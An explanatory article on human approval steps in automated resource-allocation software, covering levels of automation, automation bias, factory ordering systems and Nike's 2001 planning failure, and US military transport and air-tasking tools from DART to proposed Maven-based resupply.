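# Human approval of automated resource allocation in military and industrial planning software

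## How planning software allocates resources and where a person approves

Resource allocation means assigning limited people, vehicles, stock, power or weapons to competing uses, usually with a schedule. Haulage firms use planning software to match trucks to loads, retailers to work out what each warehouse should order, grid operators to decide which power stations run, and air forces to pair aircraft with missions. Factories and armed forces have used computers for parts of this work since the 1960s.

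Much of this software began by printing proposals, which someone who knew the business could accept, change or ignore. Many systems still work that way. Others now carry out their plan unless somebody objects in time, and some order goods or send out vehicles without anyone reviewing the individual decision. The approval step is the point at which a person must accept a plan, or may stop it, before it takes effect. Its effectiveness as a check varies widely between organisations, even when they use similar software.

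### Searching for the best plan

Suppose a dispatcher has three trucks, and three depots that each need one. The travel times in hours are:

| | Depot 1 | Depot 2 | Depot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Truck B | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Truck C | 8 | 6 | 9 |

A plan is feasible if every truck goes to one depot and every depot gets one truck. Six plans are feasible, with total travel times from 13 to 21 hours. The best sends truck A to depot 1, B to depot 3 and C to depot 2, for 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 hours. Truck B does not go to its nearest depot, because sending A there gives a lower total. Allocation is hard to do by eye because each truck's assignment affects the others.

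Let cᵢⱼ be the hours truck i takes to reach depot j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan sends it there and 0 if not. The software minimises the total Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ (the objective), subject to each truck and each depot appearing exactly once (the constraints). With n trucks and n depots there are n! feasible plans, which is about 3.6 million for ten trucks and more than two billion billion for twenty. Standard algorithms find the best plan without listing them all. A human reviewer cannot confirm by inspection that no better plan exists, and does not need to. The reviewer can usefully question whether the travel times are accurate and whether total hours is the right thing to minimise.

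Suppose the dispatcher hears by telephone that a flood has closed B's road to depot 3. The best plan is now A to depot 3, B to depot 1 and C to depot 2, at 15 hours. The closure has changed the assignments of both A and B, although A was not going to use the flooded road. A dispatcher who makes the smallest repair, leaving A alone and swapping B with C, gets an 18-hour plan. So a good override (a person's change to, or refusal of, what the software proposed) often means correcting the data and running the search again, which works only if the software accepts the correction and there is time for a second run.

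The objective can be wrong too. The table of travel times doesn't show, for example, whether a depot supplies a hospital and should get the fastest truck available. If that is true of depot 2, truck A must go there, and the best remaining plan takes 16 hours.

One military version of the allocation problem is weapon-target assignment, which matches available weapons to targets or incoming threats. A second shot at the same target adds less than the first. If one interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying a missile, two independent shots have a 91% chance, so the software has to compare the gain from a second shot at one threat with the gain from a first shot at another. The result depends on hit probabilities and target values that somebody estimated beforehand, and a reviewer looking at the finished pairing may see none of those estimates.

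### Four arrangements, and what silence means in each

There are four broad arrangements for human approval. In an advisory system, the software displays the 13-hour plan and the dispatcher decides whether to telephone the drivers. Under management by consent, the software prepares the dispatch messages but sends them only if the dispatcher approves. Under management by exception, it sends them at eight o'clock unless the dispatcher says no before then. With autonomous allocation, it sends them as soon as the search finishes, and no person reviews the individual decision.

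Management by consent and management by exception can look almost identical on a screen, but they differ when nobody responds. If a dispatcher does not respond, every truck waits under management by consent, while management by exception treats the silence as approval and lets the trucks go.

The flight computer of the Airbus A320 does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it, which is consent. The MD-11 airliner rearranges most of its own subsystems after a fault and then alerts the crew, which is autonomous action with a report afterwards. Some weapons offer a choice of modes. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) classed the Patriot air-defence system's semi-automatic mode as consent and its automatic mode as exception.

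Engineers often use a finer scale of ten levels, which goes back to Thomas Sheridan's work in the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles, but the scale has since spread to almost every field where an operator works with a computer. The right-hand column below shows which levels correspond to each of the four arrangements.

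| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advisory |
| 3 | Offers a short list | Advisory |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | Exception |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Autonomous |
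| 8 | Acts, and reports if someone asks | Autonomous |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it | Autonomous |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | Autonomous |

At level 7 a person may still be able to undo the decision by recalling a truck or cancelling an order, but this is not approval, because the plan has already taken effect. Undoing the decision may be impossible once a missile is in flight. People still choose an autonomous system's objective, its spending limits and the conditions under which it may run.

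How much a task should be automated depends partly on how predictable its consequences are. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) compares two tasks that a computer might do for a controller. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results and little risk. Sending a pilot an instruction has less certain results, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. The council concluded that tasks with more uncertainty should stay at lower levels of automation. By that reasoning, a firm could let software reorder printer paper unsupervised but require a person's approval before it commits a season's stock.

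A single scale blurs the differences between stages of work. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the truck example, the dispatcher might approve every journey by hand, while software alone collects the travel times and discards roads that it rates as slow. The decision stage would be at level 5 and the earlier stages far higher. The dispatcher could still veto any journey, but somebody else's program would already have narrowed the options.

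In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as software takes over ranking and filtering information, military officers become supervisors of choices framed elsewhere, with less time to think about them. Human control can therefore shrink even though officers keep the authority to decide. The essay reports no measurements.

The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly favoured management by consent, mostly because they wanted to keep control. They leaned more towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. These were stated preferences, and pilots might behave differently in the cockpit. But if these preferences are a fair guide, operators are most willing to let the machine act by default when they are busiest, which is also when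 they have the least attention to spare for a veto.

### Four questions about any approval step

To judge how good an organisation's check is, we need to know what the approver can see, how much time they have, whether they can refuse without penalty, and how often they do refuse, not just which arrangement the organisation uses.

A dispatcher can hardly judge a plan from a screen that shows only three pairings and an "approve" button. It would help to show the travel times, their age, the software's confidence in each, and how much worse the next-best plan would be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls for reviewers to have the system's confidence, the factors driving its output and its known limits when they make a decision. Information from outside the system matters at least as much. The news of the flood came by telephone, and no detail about an outdated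 travel time would have replaced it.

The National Research Council noted that air traffic controllers are poor at watching for rare, unexpected events and at projecting complicated flight paths. They are very effective problem-solvers when accurate information stays in view, and can clearly outperform automation on problems that require creativity or knowledge from a distant field. This gives some reason to think that people are useful as problem-solvers when they approve resource allocations. A design that hides the evidence and asks them to watch for occasional mistakes relies on monitoring, which they do poorly, and withholds the information they need to solve problems.

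The staffing needed for review is the number of items multiplied by the minutes spent on each, divided by the minutes in a day. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software produces 1,000 items a day that need approval.

| Time per item | Total work per day | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | About 21 on duty round the clock |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | About 3.5 on duty round the clock |
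| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | One person, for under six hours |

Keeping twenty-one people on duty at every hour takes more than sixty eight-hour shifts a day, which helps explain the pressure to cut the review time. A person still formally approves all 1,000 items after each cut, but can check less about each one. In half an hour, a reviewer can call the depot and check the road. Five minutes is enough to look at a map and compare the plan with the previous day's, while twenty seconds is only enough to read the line and press the button.

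Daily averages also understate how many reviewers are needed at peak times. If half the day's items arrive within two hours and cannot wait, reviewing each for even five minutes takes about 21 people.

One solution is to show the reviewer only the unusual cases. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces this approach, called management by exception, to writers on factory management. One of them, Frederick Taylor, advised managers in 1911 to read only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked anything unusually good or bad. In the 1970s engineers used computers to do the assistant's work.

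Having a person review only the exceptions saves a great deal of labour, but the difficulty then lies in deciding what counts as an exception. Dekker and Woods studied this in a proposed system in which aircraft would pick their own routes and controllers would step in only when needed. They gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers invented incidents to resolve, such as a loss of cabin pressure or a failed communication system. Controllers found early intervention hard to justify, because it reduced airspace capacity and there was still little evidence of trouble. If they waited, they had to take over when the situation was already getting worse. Software that flagged exceptions did not solve the problem, because its thresholds typically triggered alerts too early or too late.

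The study concerned a system that did not yet exist, so it could not measure how often such failures would occur in practice. But Dekker and Woods cite similar evidence from an actual industry, a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there could see little of what the process was doing and did not know how their own actions would interact with its automatic corrections, and they frequently let faults grow.

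Reviewers need formal permission to refuse a recommendation, and they need to be able to use it without penalty. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told organisations that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and that their part must be more than a token gesture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding a recommendation should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure staff by throughput.

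Penalties can be as mundane as having to write an explanation for a refusal when acceptance takes one click. In the flood example, the dispatcher turned a 13-hour plan into a 15-hour plan. Unless someone records that the 13-hour plan was impossible, a manager's dashboard would show the override as two hours of waste. A dispatcher who has to explain that every week may stop making the telephone calls.

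The override rate, or how often reviewers refuse the software's plan, is the easiest of these measures to count, but it is not very informative on its own. A very low rate is equally consistent with excellent software whose plans rarely need changes and poor software whose reviewer is inattentive.

The override rate, which is the share of items a reviewer changes, can be the same when far more errors go out. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software gets 10 of its 1,000 daily items wrong and the reviewer changes only those 10. The override rate is 1%, and no errors go out. If the software instead gets 100 items wrong and the reviewer changes only 10 of those, the rate is still 1%, but 90 errors go out. In general, the override rate is ed + (1 − e)f, where e is the share of items the software gets wrong, d is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of good items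 the reviewer changes anyway. The override rate alone is not enough to determine all three. A high rate may reflect bad software or a reviewer who changes good items, and experiments are needed to find out whether human changes improve plans at all.

Pooling different decisions makes the rate even harder to interpret. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager approves two outcomes but really reviews only one. The manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a single click because of a low automated score.

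### Automation bias

Even diligent reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) quotes the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 description of it as substituting an automated recommendation for vigilant reasoning. The paper links this bias to Lisanne Bainbridge's earlier observation that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they do worst. A reviewer who has seen 500 sound plans in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound.

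The bias produces two kinds of mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found people missing problems that an automated system failed to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. In the truck example, the dispatcher might not think about the road because no warning appeared, or might send B to depot 3 despite having heard about the flood. The effect's strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

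Giving reviewers more time may not be enough to make them check carefully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with software for pathologists, finds the earlier research on time pressure inconclusive, with effects that may depend on the task. A twenty-second review is still too short for most kinds of checking, whatever the reviewer's state of mind.

An organisation needs more than the override count to tell a good planner from a passive reviewer. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, the number of cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. Using it requires reviewers to commit to a judgment before they see the software's proposal. Committing first also reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites, although people like such designs less. It is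 hardly practical for a plan with hundreds of trucks, because no reviewer could draw up a rival plan first.

An organisation can test a reviewer by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer blocks, with a safeguard so that none of them takes effect. If the reviewer blocks only two out of twenty, a low override rate is no longer reassuring. The organisation would then have to find out whether the reviewer had stopped checking or the screen gave them no way to spot the other eighteen.

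## Factory ordering software from the 1960s to Nike's failure in 2001

A bicycle factory has to decide which parts to order, how many, and when. Since the 1960s, many manufacturers have done this using material requirements planning (MRP), software that turns a schedule of finished products into dated orders for parts. Joseph Orlicky, an engineer at IBM, worked out its first principles in 1964 and wrote the first book about it in 1975, according to Worlddisk's *Joseph Orlicky*.

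### From a production schedule to a list of orders

Suppose the factory has promised 100 bicycles for week 6 and has 30 in stock. Assembly takes a week. Each bicycle needs two wheels. The storeroom has 40 wheels, and the supplier takes two weeks to deliver more.

| | Needed | In stock | Shortfall | Lead time | Start or order in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 100 in week 6 | 30 | 70 | 1 week | Week 5 |
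| Wheels | 140 in week 5 | 40 | 100 | 2 weeks | Week 3 |

The program subtracts the stock from the quantity needed, then counts back from the due date by the lead time, which is how long the item takes to make or buy. Assembling 70 bicycles in week 5 requires 140 wheels that week, so the program repeats the calculation for wheels and proposes ordering 100 of them in week 3. It does the same for every other part, down to the raw materials.

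The quantities can also reflect costs. IBM's *Communications Oriented Production Information and Control System* (1972), a set of manuals known as COPICS that described a design for running a factory by computer, gives an example in which placing an order costs $60 and holding a $10 part for one period costs 20 cents. The factory needs 85 parts in period 2, 220 in period 3 and 175 in period 4. Buying the 220 one period early adds $44 in holding costs, which is less than the cost of another order. Buying the 175 two periods early as well would raise the total holding cost to $114, so the program proposes one order for 305 parts. A planner who sees only "305" cannot tell that the factory needs just 85 of them in period 2.

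Errors in the stock records also lead to wrong orders. If the records show 30 bicycles but the storeroom holds only 20, the factory must build 80 and buy 120 wheels. The proposed order for 100 wheels looks normal but is 20 short. IBM warned that where clerks entered transactions in daily batches, a record could stay wrong for two days, a delay it considered exceptionally good by the standards of the time.

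### Planned, firm and released orders

The order for 100 wheels starts as a planned order, which commits nobody to anything. The program can change its date or quantity whenever the schedule changes. A planner who has made a special arrangement with the supplier can turn it into a firm planned order. IISE's *Operations & Inventory Planning & Control*, a glossary from the industrial engineers' professional institute, defines this as an order frozen in quantity and time, which the computer may not change automatically. Once the order is released, the buyer can buy the wheels or the workshop can start making them.

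IBM gave these decisions to an "inventory administrator", who authorised releases, cancelled or rescheduled released orders, and decided who got scarce parts when the program produced no clear choice. "Inventories are managed by people, not by computer systems," the manual states. Because this was management by consent, refusing the order for wheels or approving it late could stop assembly in week 5.

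The program queued requests for action in order of priority, so the administrator did not read through every order. Planners now call many of these requests "exception messages", which the *Supply Planning Glossary* describes as alerts that a situation needs an action or a decision. The action might be to release an order, bring it forward or cancel it.

The queue could easily fill with trivial messages, because a small change to one assembly can shift the dates of all the parts below it. To limit this, IBM let factories set how many days a date could move before the program acted. Most messages could wait for a daily batch, but some could not, because after a day's delay it might be too late to cancel a purchase order.

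Many later systems also have a time fence, a date before which the program may not change the plan by itself. Say it is week 1, the fence runs to the end of week 3, and the customer now wants 120 bicycles. The factory needs to buy 140 wheels instead of 100, but the order date falls inside the fence. The program leaves the order at 100 and sends the planner a message. If the fence ended with week 2, the program would change the order to 140 by itself.

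Fences can be less strict than this. In Oracle's planning software, a factory that makes an item at a steady daily rate can limit how far the program may propose cutting that rate inside the fence. A limit of zero prevents it from proposing any cut, and a blank field lets it propose a cut of any size.

IBM hoped that accurate records would give people enough confidence in the program to accept its recommendations and "refrain from additional checking, verification, and double-guessing of the figures". That confidence makes sense for a clerk who would otherwise recount the storeroom every morning, but it can turn into automation bias in an administrator who approves orders.

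The manual also gives a reason to distrust unaided human judgement. Someone blamed for a severe shortage tends to hold more stock afterwards, because shortages damage relations with the production department, while high stocks can be "explained" to top management. An override may therefore do more to protect the planner from blame than to help the factory.

### Approval as a setting

*COPICS Volume 7* (1972) describes an IBM design in which the computer can generate and release orders for low-value items without any action by the buyer. The purchasing department chooses which items to treat this way, so that buyers can concentrate on critical, expensive goods.

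For everything else, the buyer saw a recommended supplier, quantity and price, and could look up rival quotations and the stock position. IBM's examples of good reasons to override the recommendation included production trouble at the supplier's plant and a one-off bargain. A buyer who held an order back had to enter a reason code, and the system compiled reports on the delays. If a buyer cut an order enough to cause a shortage, the system automatically notified the administrator.

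The design allowed more automation inside the factory. When a workshop order was needed earlier or later than planned, the program could ask the administrator to approve a new due date or change the date itself. IBM saw little benefit in holding such changes for approval, and expected the administrator to approve most of them anyway. By contrast, the glossary of the consultancy Oliver Wight lists automatic rescheduling of orders already under way as "not recommended".

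Later business software made these choices ordinary settings. One setting converts proposals into purchase orders automatically, and another sends orders above a set value to a manager for approval. At $15 per wheel, the order for 100 wheels comes to $1,500, so it goes straight to the supplier if the limit is $2,000 but waits for a manager's signature if the limit is $1,000. Raising the limit can move thousands of orders from management by consent to autonomous allocation, although the purchase orders look the same.

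A value limit is a reasonable way to reduce the number of orders a manager must review, but it catches only some kinds of mistake. A thousand wrong orders of $400 each can pass under a $500 limit and cost $400,000. If the stock record shows 400 wheels when the storeroom holds 40, the program orders none, so the manager has no order to review and the factory discovers the error when it runs out of wheels.

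### What happened at Nike

MRP takes the production schedule as given. Demand-planning software works one step earlier, forecasting what customers will buy, as machine-learning ordering systems now do for retailers. In June 2000 the sportswear company Nike began using demand- and supply-planning software from i2 Technologies, a Dallas firm. One program forecast sales and the other planned the manufacture of particular products.

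CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, a 2004 magazine article based partly on interviews with Nike executives, reports that the system ordered thousands more Air Garnett sneakers than customers wanted and thousands fewer Air Jordans. The Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*, published in April 2001, reports that Nike made 5 million pairs of spring styles for which it had no orders, while popular models were scarce or late.

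On 26 February 2001, Nike cut its earnings forecast for the quarter from between $0.50 and $0.55 a share to between $0.34 and $0.38 (*Form 8-K*, 2001). Chairman Philip Knight said the company had already expected a flat quarter because of weak US footwear sales, and that the new planning systems had then caused shortages, excesses and late deliveries. Nike later reported the quarter's results in its *Form 10-Q* (2001).

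| Quarter ending in February | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $2,161.6 million | $2,170.1 million |
| US footwear revenue | $858.9 million | $734.3 million |
| Gross margin | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Net profit | $145.3 million | $97.4 million |

Accounts of the failure usually put the damage at about $100 million, but that figure refers to lost sales, not profit. Nike's filing does not separate the software's share of the fall in profit from the effects of weak demand for mid-priced shoes and a weak euro. Nike earned $0.35 a share, $0.15 to $0.20 below its original forecast, a shortfall of roughly $41 million to $55 million in profit. Since that forecast already allowed for some weakness in footwear, the shortfall is a better measure of the surprise than the whole year-on-year fall, though it still includes anything else that went worse than expected.

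Nike (2001) reported that its full-year profit rose 1.8%, to $589.7 million. It expected to keep selling off the excess stock through the first half of the next financial year. The share price fell by about 20%, according to CIO, and shareholders sued. A federal judge dismissed their complaint but allowed them to file a new one (*In re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation*, King, 2002).

### Software, data, rollout or review

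Knight complained about what Nike had got for $400 million, the projected cost of the whole supply-chain project. Nike later said the i2 system accounted for only $10 million of that, though some observers thought the system had cost more. Nike said the software had fallen short in performance and functionality. i2's executives said the software itself was not to blame and pointed to Nike's customised implementation.

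There is evidence for both positions. CIO, drawing on documents from the shareholders' lawsuits, describes a system that crashed under tens of millions of product numbers, could take a minute to record an entry, and ignored some orders while duplicating others. But the two i2 programs also used different business rules and data formats, and Nike had customised them heavily to work with its old computers. Nike also chose to install them before the larger SAP business system that was due to replace those computers. The documents came from people suing the companies, so they are not neutral, although Nike conceded that the system was slow, had bugs and integrated badly.

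*Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*, in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, reports that Nike placed some orders in both the old system and the new one during the rollout. Better forecasting would not have prevented these duplicate orders. i2 could also cite Dell, which the Los Angeles Times described as a satisfied customer with less than five days of stock. Dell had spent a lot of time training its staff well before its system went live. Nike's chief information officer, Gordon Steele, later accepted that Nike could have taken longer over the rollout and prepared its planners better.

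It is harder to tell how much human review failed, because the public accounts do not show how many factory orders the systems' roughly 200 planners at Nike checked or whether they could stop one. The accounts do show that checking would have been hard. The demand-planning software deleted ordering data six to eight weeks after entry, so planners could not look up what they had asked each factory to make. CIO puts Nike's range at 120,000 products, an average of 600 per planner. At a minute per entry, a planner would spend ten hours just waiting for the system to record one change to each product.

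Human approval was also poorly suited to catching some of the errors. A planner may notice an order for far too many Air Garnetts, but will not see an order for Air Jordans that the system has lost. Finding the lost order requires comparing the factory orders with an independent record of what retailers want.

Nike had such a record, because retailers ordered 90% of their sneakers six months ahead. But its manufacturing cycle took nine months, so factories regularly started on shoes before the retailers' orders arrived. This "pre-building" made up about 30% of production, so a factory order without a matching retailer order was not suspicious in itself. The long cycle may also explain why Nike issued a profit warning in February 2001 even though it said it had fixed the software by November 2000, since the fix could not affect shoes that had already been made.

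### What Nike changed

Nike's first repairs added manual work. Programmers, quality-assurance staff and business staff downloaded data from the demand planner and reloaded it into the supply planner, sometimes every week. Consultants also built databases to bypass parts of the i2 software.

In spring 2001 Nike moved short- and medium-range sneaker planning out of i2's demand planner and into its SAP system, which relied more on actual orders and invoices than on predictions. It kept the i2 planner for clothing. Nike continued to forecast demand. Roland Wolfram, the vice president then in charge of operations and technology, told CIO that Nike ran its historical models "and then people look at it to make sure it makes sense". Planners trusted the models more for reliable sellers. For new or volatile products they relied more on their own judgement and on talking to retailers.

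Nike also took the SAP rollout more slowly, one region at a time. Its US customer service staff could not use the system until they had finished 140 to 180 hours of training. Before the US changeover in November 2001, Nike shipped an unusually large share of its December orders early, according to Statementdog's transcript of Nike's earnings call. Steele reported no disruption to the business from the first three regional launches.

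The results were good, though most of the figures came from Nike. Baseline reported that Nike's finance chief credited a tighter supply chain and cleaner inventories with 75% of a later rise in gross margin, from 41.4% to 43.0%. Wolfram said the manufacturing cycle had fallen from nine months to six, but retailers told a Wells Fargo analyst that it was still closer to nine. Wolfram also said pre-building had dropped from 30% of production to around 3%. If so, planners had a much better chance of spotting a bad order, because a large batch of shoes that no retailer had asked for would now look unusual.

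## Military transport, resupply and air tasking from the 1991 Gulf War to 2026

An army going overseas must plan what has to arrive, where and by what date, much as a factory works back from its production schedule. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, US planners had to divide a limited fleet of aircraft and ships among thousands of loads bound for the Persian Gulf. They received two new programs during the crisis. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) tested whether everything in a deployment plan could be transported in time, and the Airlift Deployment Analysis System (ADANS) scheduled the flights.

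### DART and the deployment plan

Each US deployment plan relies on a database of "movement requirements". Each entry describes a unit or a cargo, its size, its route and the dates by which it must load and arrive. In 1990 these databases were so awkward to edit that creating or changing one often took longer than the crisis it addressed, according to Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had started DART as a testbed for planning research. It became a working tool in autumn 1990 in response to urgent requests from the US Transportation Command, and planners there and at US European Command used it over the winter.

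Suppose 12,000 tons of equipment must arrive by air within ten days. The planner has 90 aircraft that carry 30 tons each, and a round trip takes three days. An average of 30 aircraft land each day, delivering 900 tons in total, so the move takes a little over 13 days. If the airfield can unload only 20 aircraft a day, the rate falls to 600 tons a day and the move takes 20 days. DART checked whole plans in this way by simulating the aircraft, ships and ports.

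Planners could edit almost every input to the check: dates, routes, ports, the number of aircraft and ships, the priority of each unit, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. One screen showed units that would arrive on time as white bars and late units as red bars. The planner could change an input and run the simulation again. With the older systems, days often passed between running a simulation and acting on its results. Berliner and colleagues put the delay at minutes with DART, and thought the planner's skill with the tools was now the main limit on analysis.

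One command changed a unit's latest acceptable arrival date to the date the simulation had found feasible. In the example, it would move the deadline from day 10 to day 20 and turn the red bar white, although the equipment would arrive no sooner. A planner could have a good reason to do this, since the original date might have been a guess and other units need a realistic one. But an officer who saw only the finished plan would see nothing late, and would have to compare the new dates with the old ones to notice the change.

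DART also helped planners find mistakes. It could list every entry with dates in the wrong order, more passengers than the unit's authorised strength, or cargo that was routed by air but could not fly. These checks mattered because nobody could read a whole plan closely in a crisis. The design target was to edit and refine a plan with about 7,000 movement requirements in six hours. That allows about three seconds per requirement for one planner, or 18 seconds if six planners divide the work, so planners changed large groups of entries with single commands.

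DART was an advisory system. Its simulations worked on a copy of the plan, and planners changed the plan itself through a separate editor. They then returned the data to the main joint planning system, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the armed services and the regional commands used to update, approve and distribute operation plans. Approval therefore took place outside DART, and the people who gave it might never have seen the simulation.

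Researchers soon connected DART to software that wrote plans. *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski, 1996) describes SOCAP, a program its developers demonstrated at the Pentagon and US Central Command in early 1992. A planner chose a type of mission, such as a show of force, and SOCAP filled in threats, forces and movements over five levels of detail. The planner made further choices along the way. Another program added supporting units, and DART then tested whether the resulting force could be transported.

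Critics objected that SOCAP could not represent principles such as economy of force (using no more force than a task needs). Bienkowski replied that they overlooked its value for exploring alternatives and doing tedious detailed planning. A planner who makes the choices at each level can supply the missing judgement, but DART's final check covered only transport, so a poor military plan could still pass it. The demonstrations showed that the approach was feasible but did not establish that it worked in operations.

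### ADANS and the Gulf airlift

The Military Airlift Command had to assign an aircraft and a crew to each load. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* (1992) describes a typical mission to the Gulf as a three-day round trip that passed through at least seven airfields, burned almost a million pounds of fuel and cost $280,000. The command averaged more than 100 of these missions a day during the war, so about 300 were under way at any time and each day's missions cost about $28 million. By 7 August 1991 the airlift had carried more than 966,000 passengers and 774,000 tons of cargo on over 25,000 missions.

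Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the scheduling system ADANS with the Military Airlift Command. *A decision support system for the Military Airlift Command* describes its four parts, which are scheduling algorithms, a database, a user interface and communications. Within three months, schedulers had tools to manage data on loads and available resources, build and analyse a schedule, and send it to the command's worldwide control system. The objective was to deliver as much as possible on time.

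*A Planning Heuristic for Military Airlift* proposed another method for ADANS, a heuristic that quickly looks for a good plan without guaranteeing the best one. The developers expected its speed to let people at the command compare and choose among more options during peacetime planning.

The published summaries describe ADANS as decision support but do not identify who released each schedule. The workload would have allowed a real check, since one officer spending five minutes per mission could review 100 missions in a little over eight hours. But reviewing missions one at a time would not reveal every conflict, because two missions that each look sensible can still need the same crew or parking space.

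### Did DART repay 30 years of AI research?

People often repeat the claim that DART's use in the Gulf paid back everything the US government had spent on AI research over 30 years. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, attributes the claim to a Department of Commerce report but gives no calculation. Tate was introducing a volume of papers from the research programme that had produced DART.

Charles (1995), in *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*, dates the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* to August 1994 and summarises its warning that the United States was losing its lead in AI because of slow commercialisation and falling federal funding. The report drew on a survey and expert advice, which can gather informed opinions about DART's value, but measuring that value requires an estimate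 of what the deployment would have cost without DART, as well as the total research spending over the three decades.

The timing also counts against the claim. Planners began using DART in the winter of 1990–91, months after the first forces had left for the Gulf, so it could not have saved money on the early part of the deployment. Berliner and colleagues also describe the benefit as faster planning, which is not a direct measure of money saved.

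It is easier to believe the more modest claim that DART paid back the research programme's own funding. At $280,000 each, 25,000 airlift missions would have cost about $7 billion, so a saving of 1% would have covered the $66 million that Tate gives as the programme's total funding from 1989 to 1998. But nobody has shown that DART saved that 1%, and the government's AI spending over 30 years was far larger than one programme's budget. Although Tate's sentence is good evidence that the department made the larger claim, it does little to show that the claim was true.

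### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Air forces also have to allocate aircraft to targets. The US military does this through the joint air tasking cycle, which produces a new set of orders for each 24-hour period of flying. The staff of an air operations center plan the missions for the commander responsible for the air campaign. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the cycle's timeline to the Vietnam War. A 2024 Air Force manual still uses that timeline.

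| Hours before flying starts | Work | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives | Air operations directive |
| 60 to 36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets | Prioritised target list |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons and allocate aircraft | Master air attack plan |
| 18 to 12 | Work out the details of every flight | Air tasking order |
| 0 | Fly the missions for 24 hours | Mission reports |

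Some stages overlap, and staff assess results during and after the flying. Because planning starts three days ahead and every day needs its own order, staff are normally preparing three future orders while crews fly the current one.

The target list locks 36 hours before flying starts. For each target, planners choose a weapon according to the effect they want. Making a building unusable for a few days may take a different weapon from destroying its contents. They then look for an aircraft that can carry the weapon through the expected air defences, and for a qualified crew. The mission may also need escorts, electronic jamming, a rescue team on call and tankers to refuel the aircraft in flight.

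To keep planning manageable, squadrons usually offer a set number of flights per day with a general-purpose weapon load. Planners match those flights to targets and leave the detailed mission planning to the squadrons. If a target needs a special load, the planners and the squadron have to work out a solution together, and may give the target to another unit. Often, not every target has an ideal match, so planners repeat the process until they have a plan that crews can fly.

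The master air attack plan brings these assignments together about 24 hours before flying. The air tasking order then gives each flight its callsign, radio frequencies, target times and refuelling points. Separate documents cover special instructions and airspace control. Software called the Theater Battle Management Core System has generated these documents for decades, but the work leading up to them still relies heavily on spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides.

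Manual preparation is not necessarily safer. Classification rules or poor communications often force staff at different headquarters to edit separate copies of a file. If one team moves a target to the no-strike list while another works from an old copy, the target can stay in the second team's plan. An officer who reviews that plan carefully may still approve an attack on civilians or friendly troops.

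The cycle is also slow to absorb changes. If a commander asks for 30 different targets with a day's notice, each new mission takes aircraft from an old one, which may free a tanker in the wrong place or leave another flight without an escort. A separate process handles urgent targets, but it has only a few aircraft on alert. One of the study's authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated by these delays during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

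### Proposals for faster drafts

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using AI decision-support software for ammunition supply and air tasking. The complete systems they describe do not exist, and their figures are estimates of what such systems could do.

The ammunition proposal builds on the Maven Smart System, an AI software system. One Army corps says it lets 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. If artillery units choose targets faster, they will use their shells faster. Resupply currently starts when each unit reports its stocks and expected use over the next one to three days. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Officers check them, find out what the depots hold, write an order and arrange trucks and routes.

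Under the proposal, Maven would use planned fire missions and current stocks to keep an ammunition order drafted at all times. The draft would wait until the appropriate commander decided to review and send it, which is management by consent. Routing software could also draw up a delivery plan in minutes.

Old data could still make the review ineffective, as wrong stock records can in a factory. If a battery has fired many of its shells since its last report, the software may draft the resupply order too late, and the commander has no order to review until it does.

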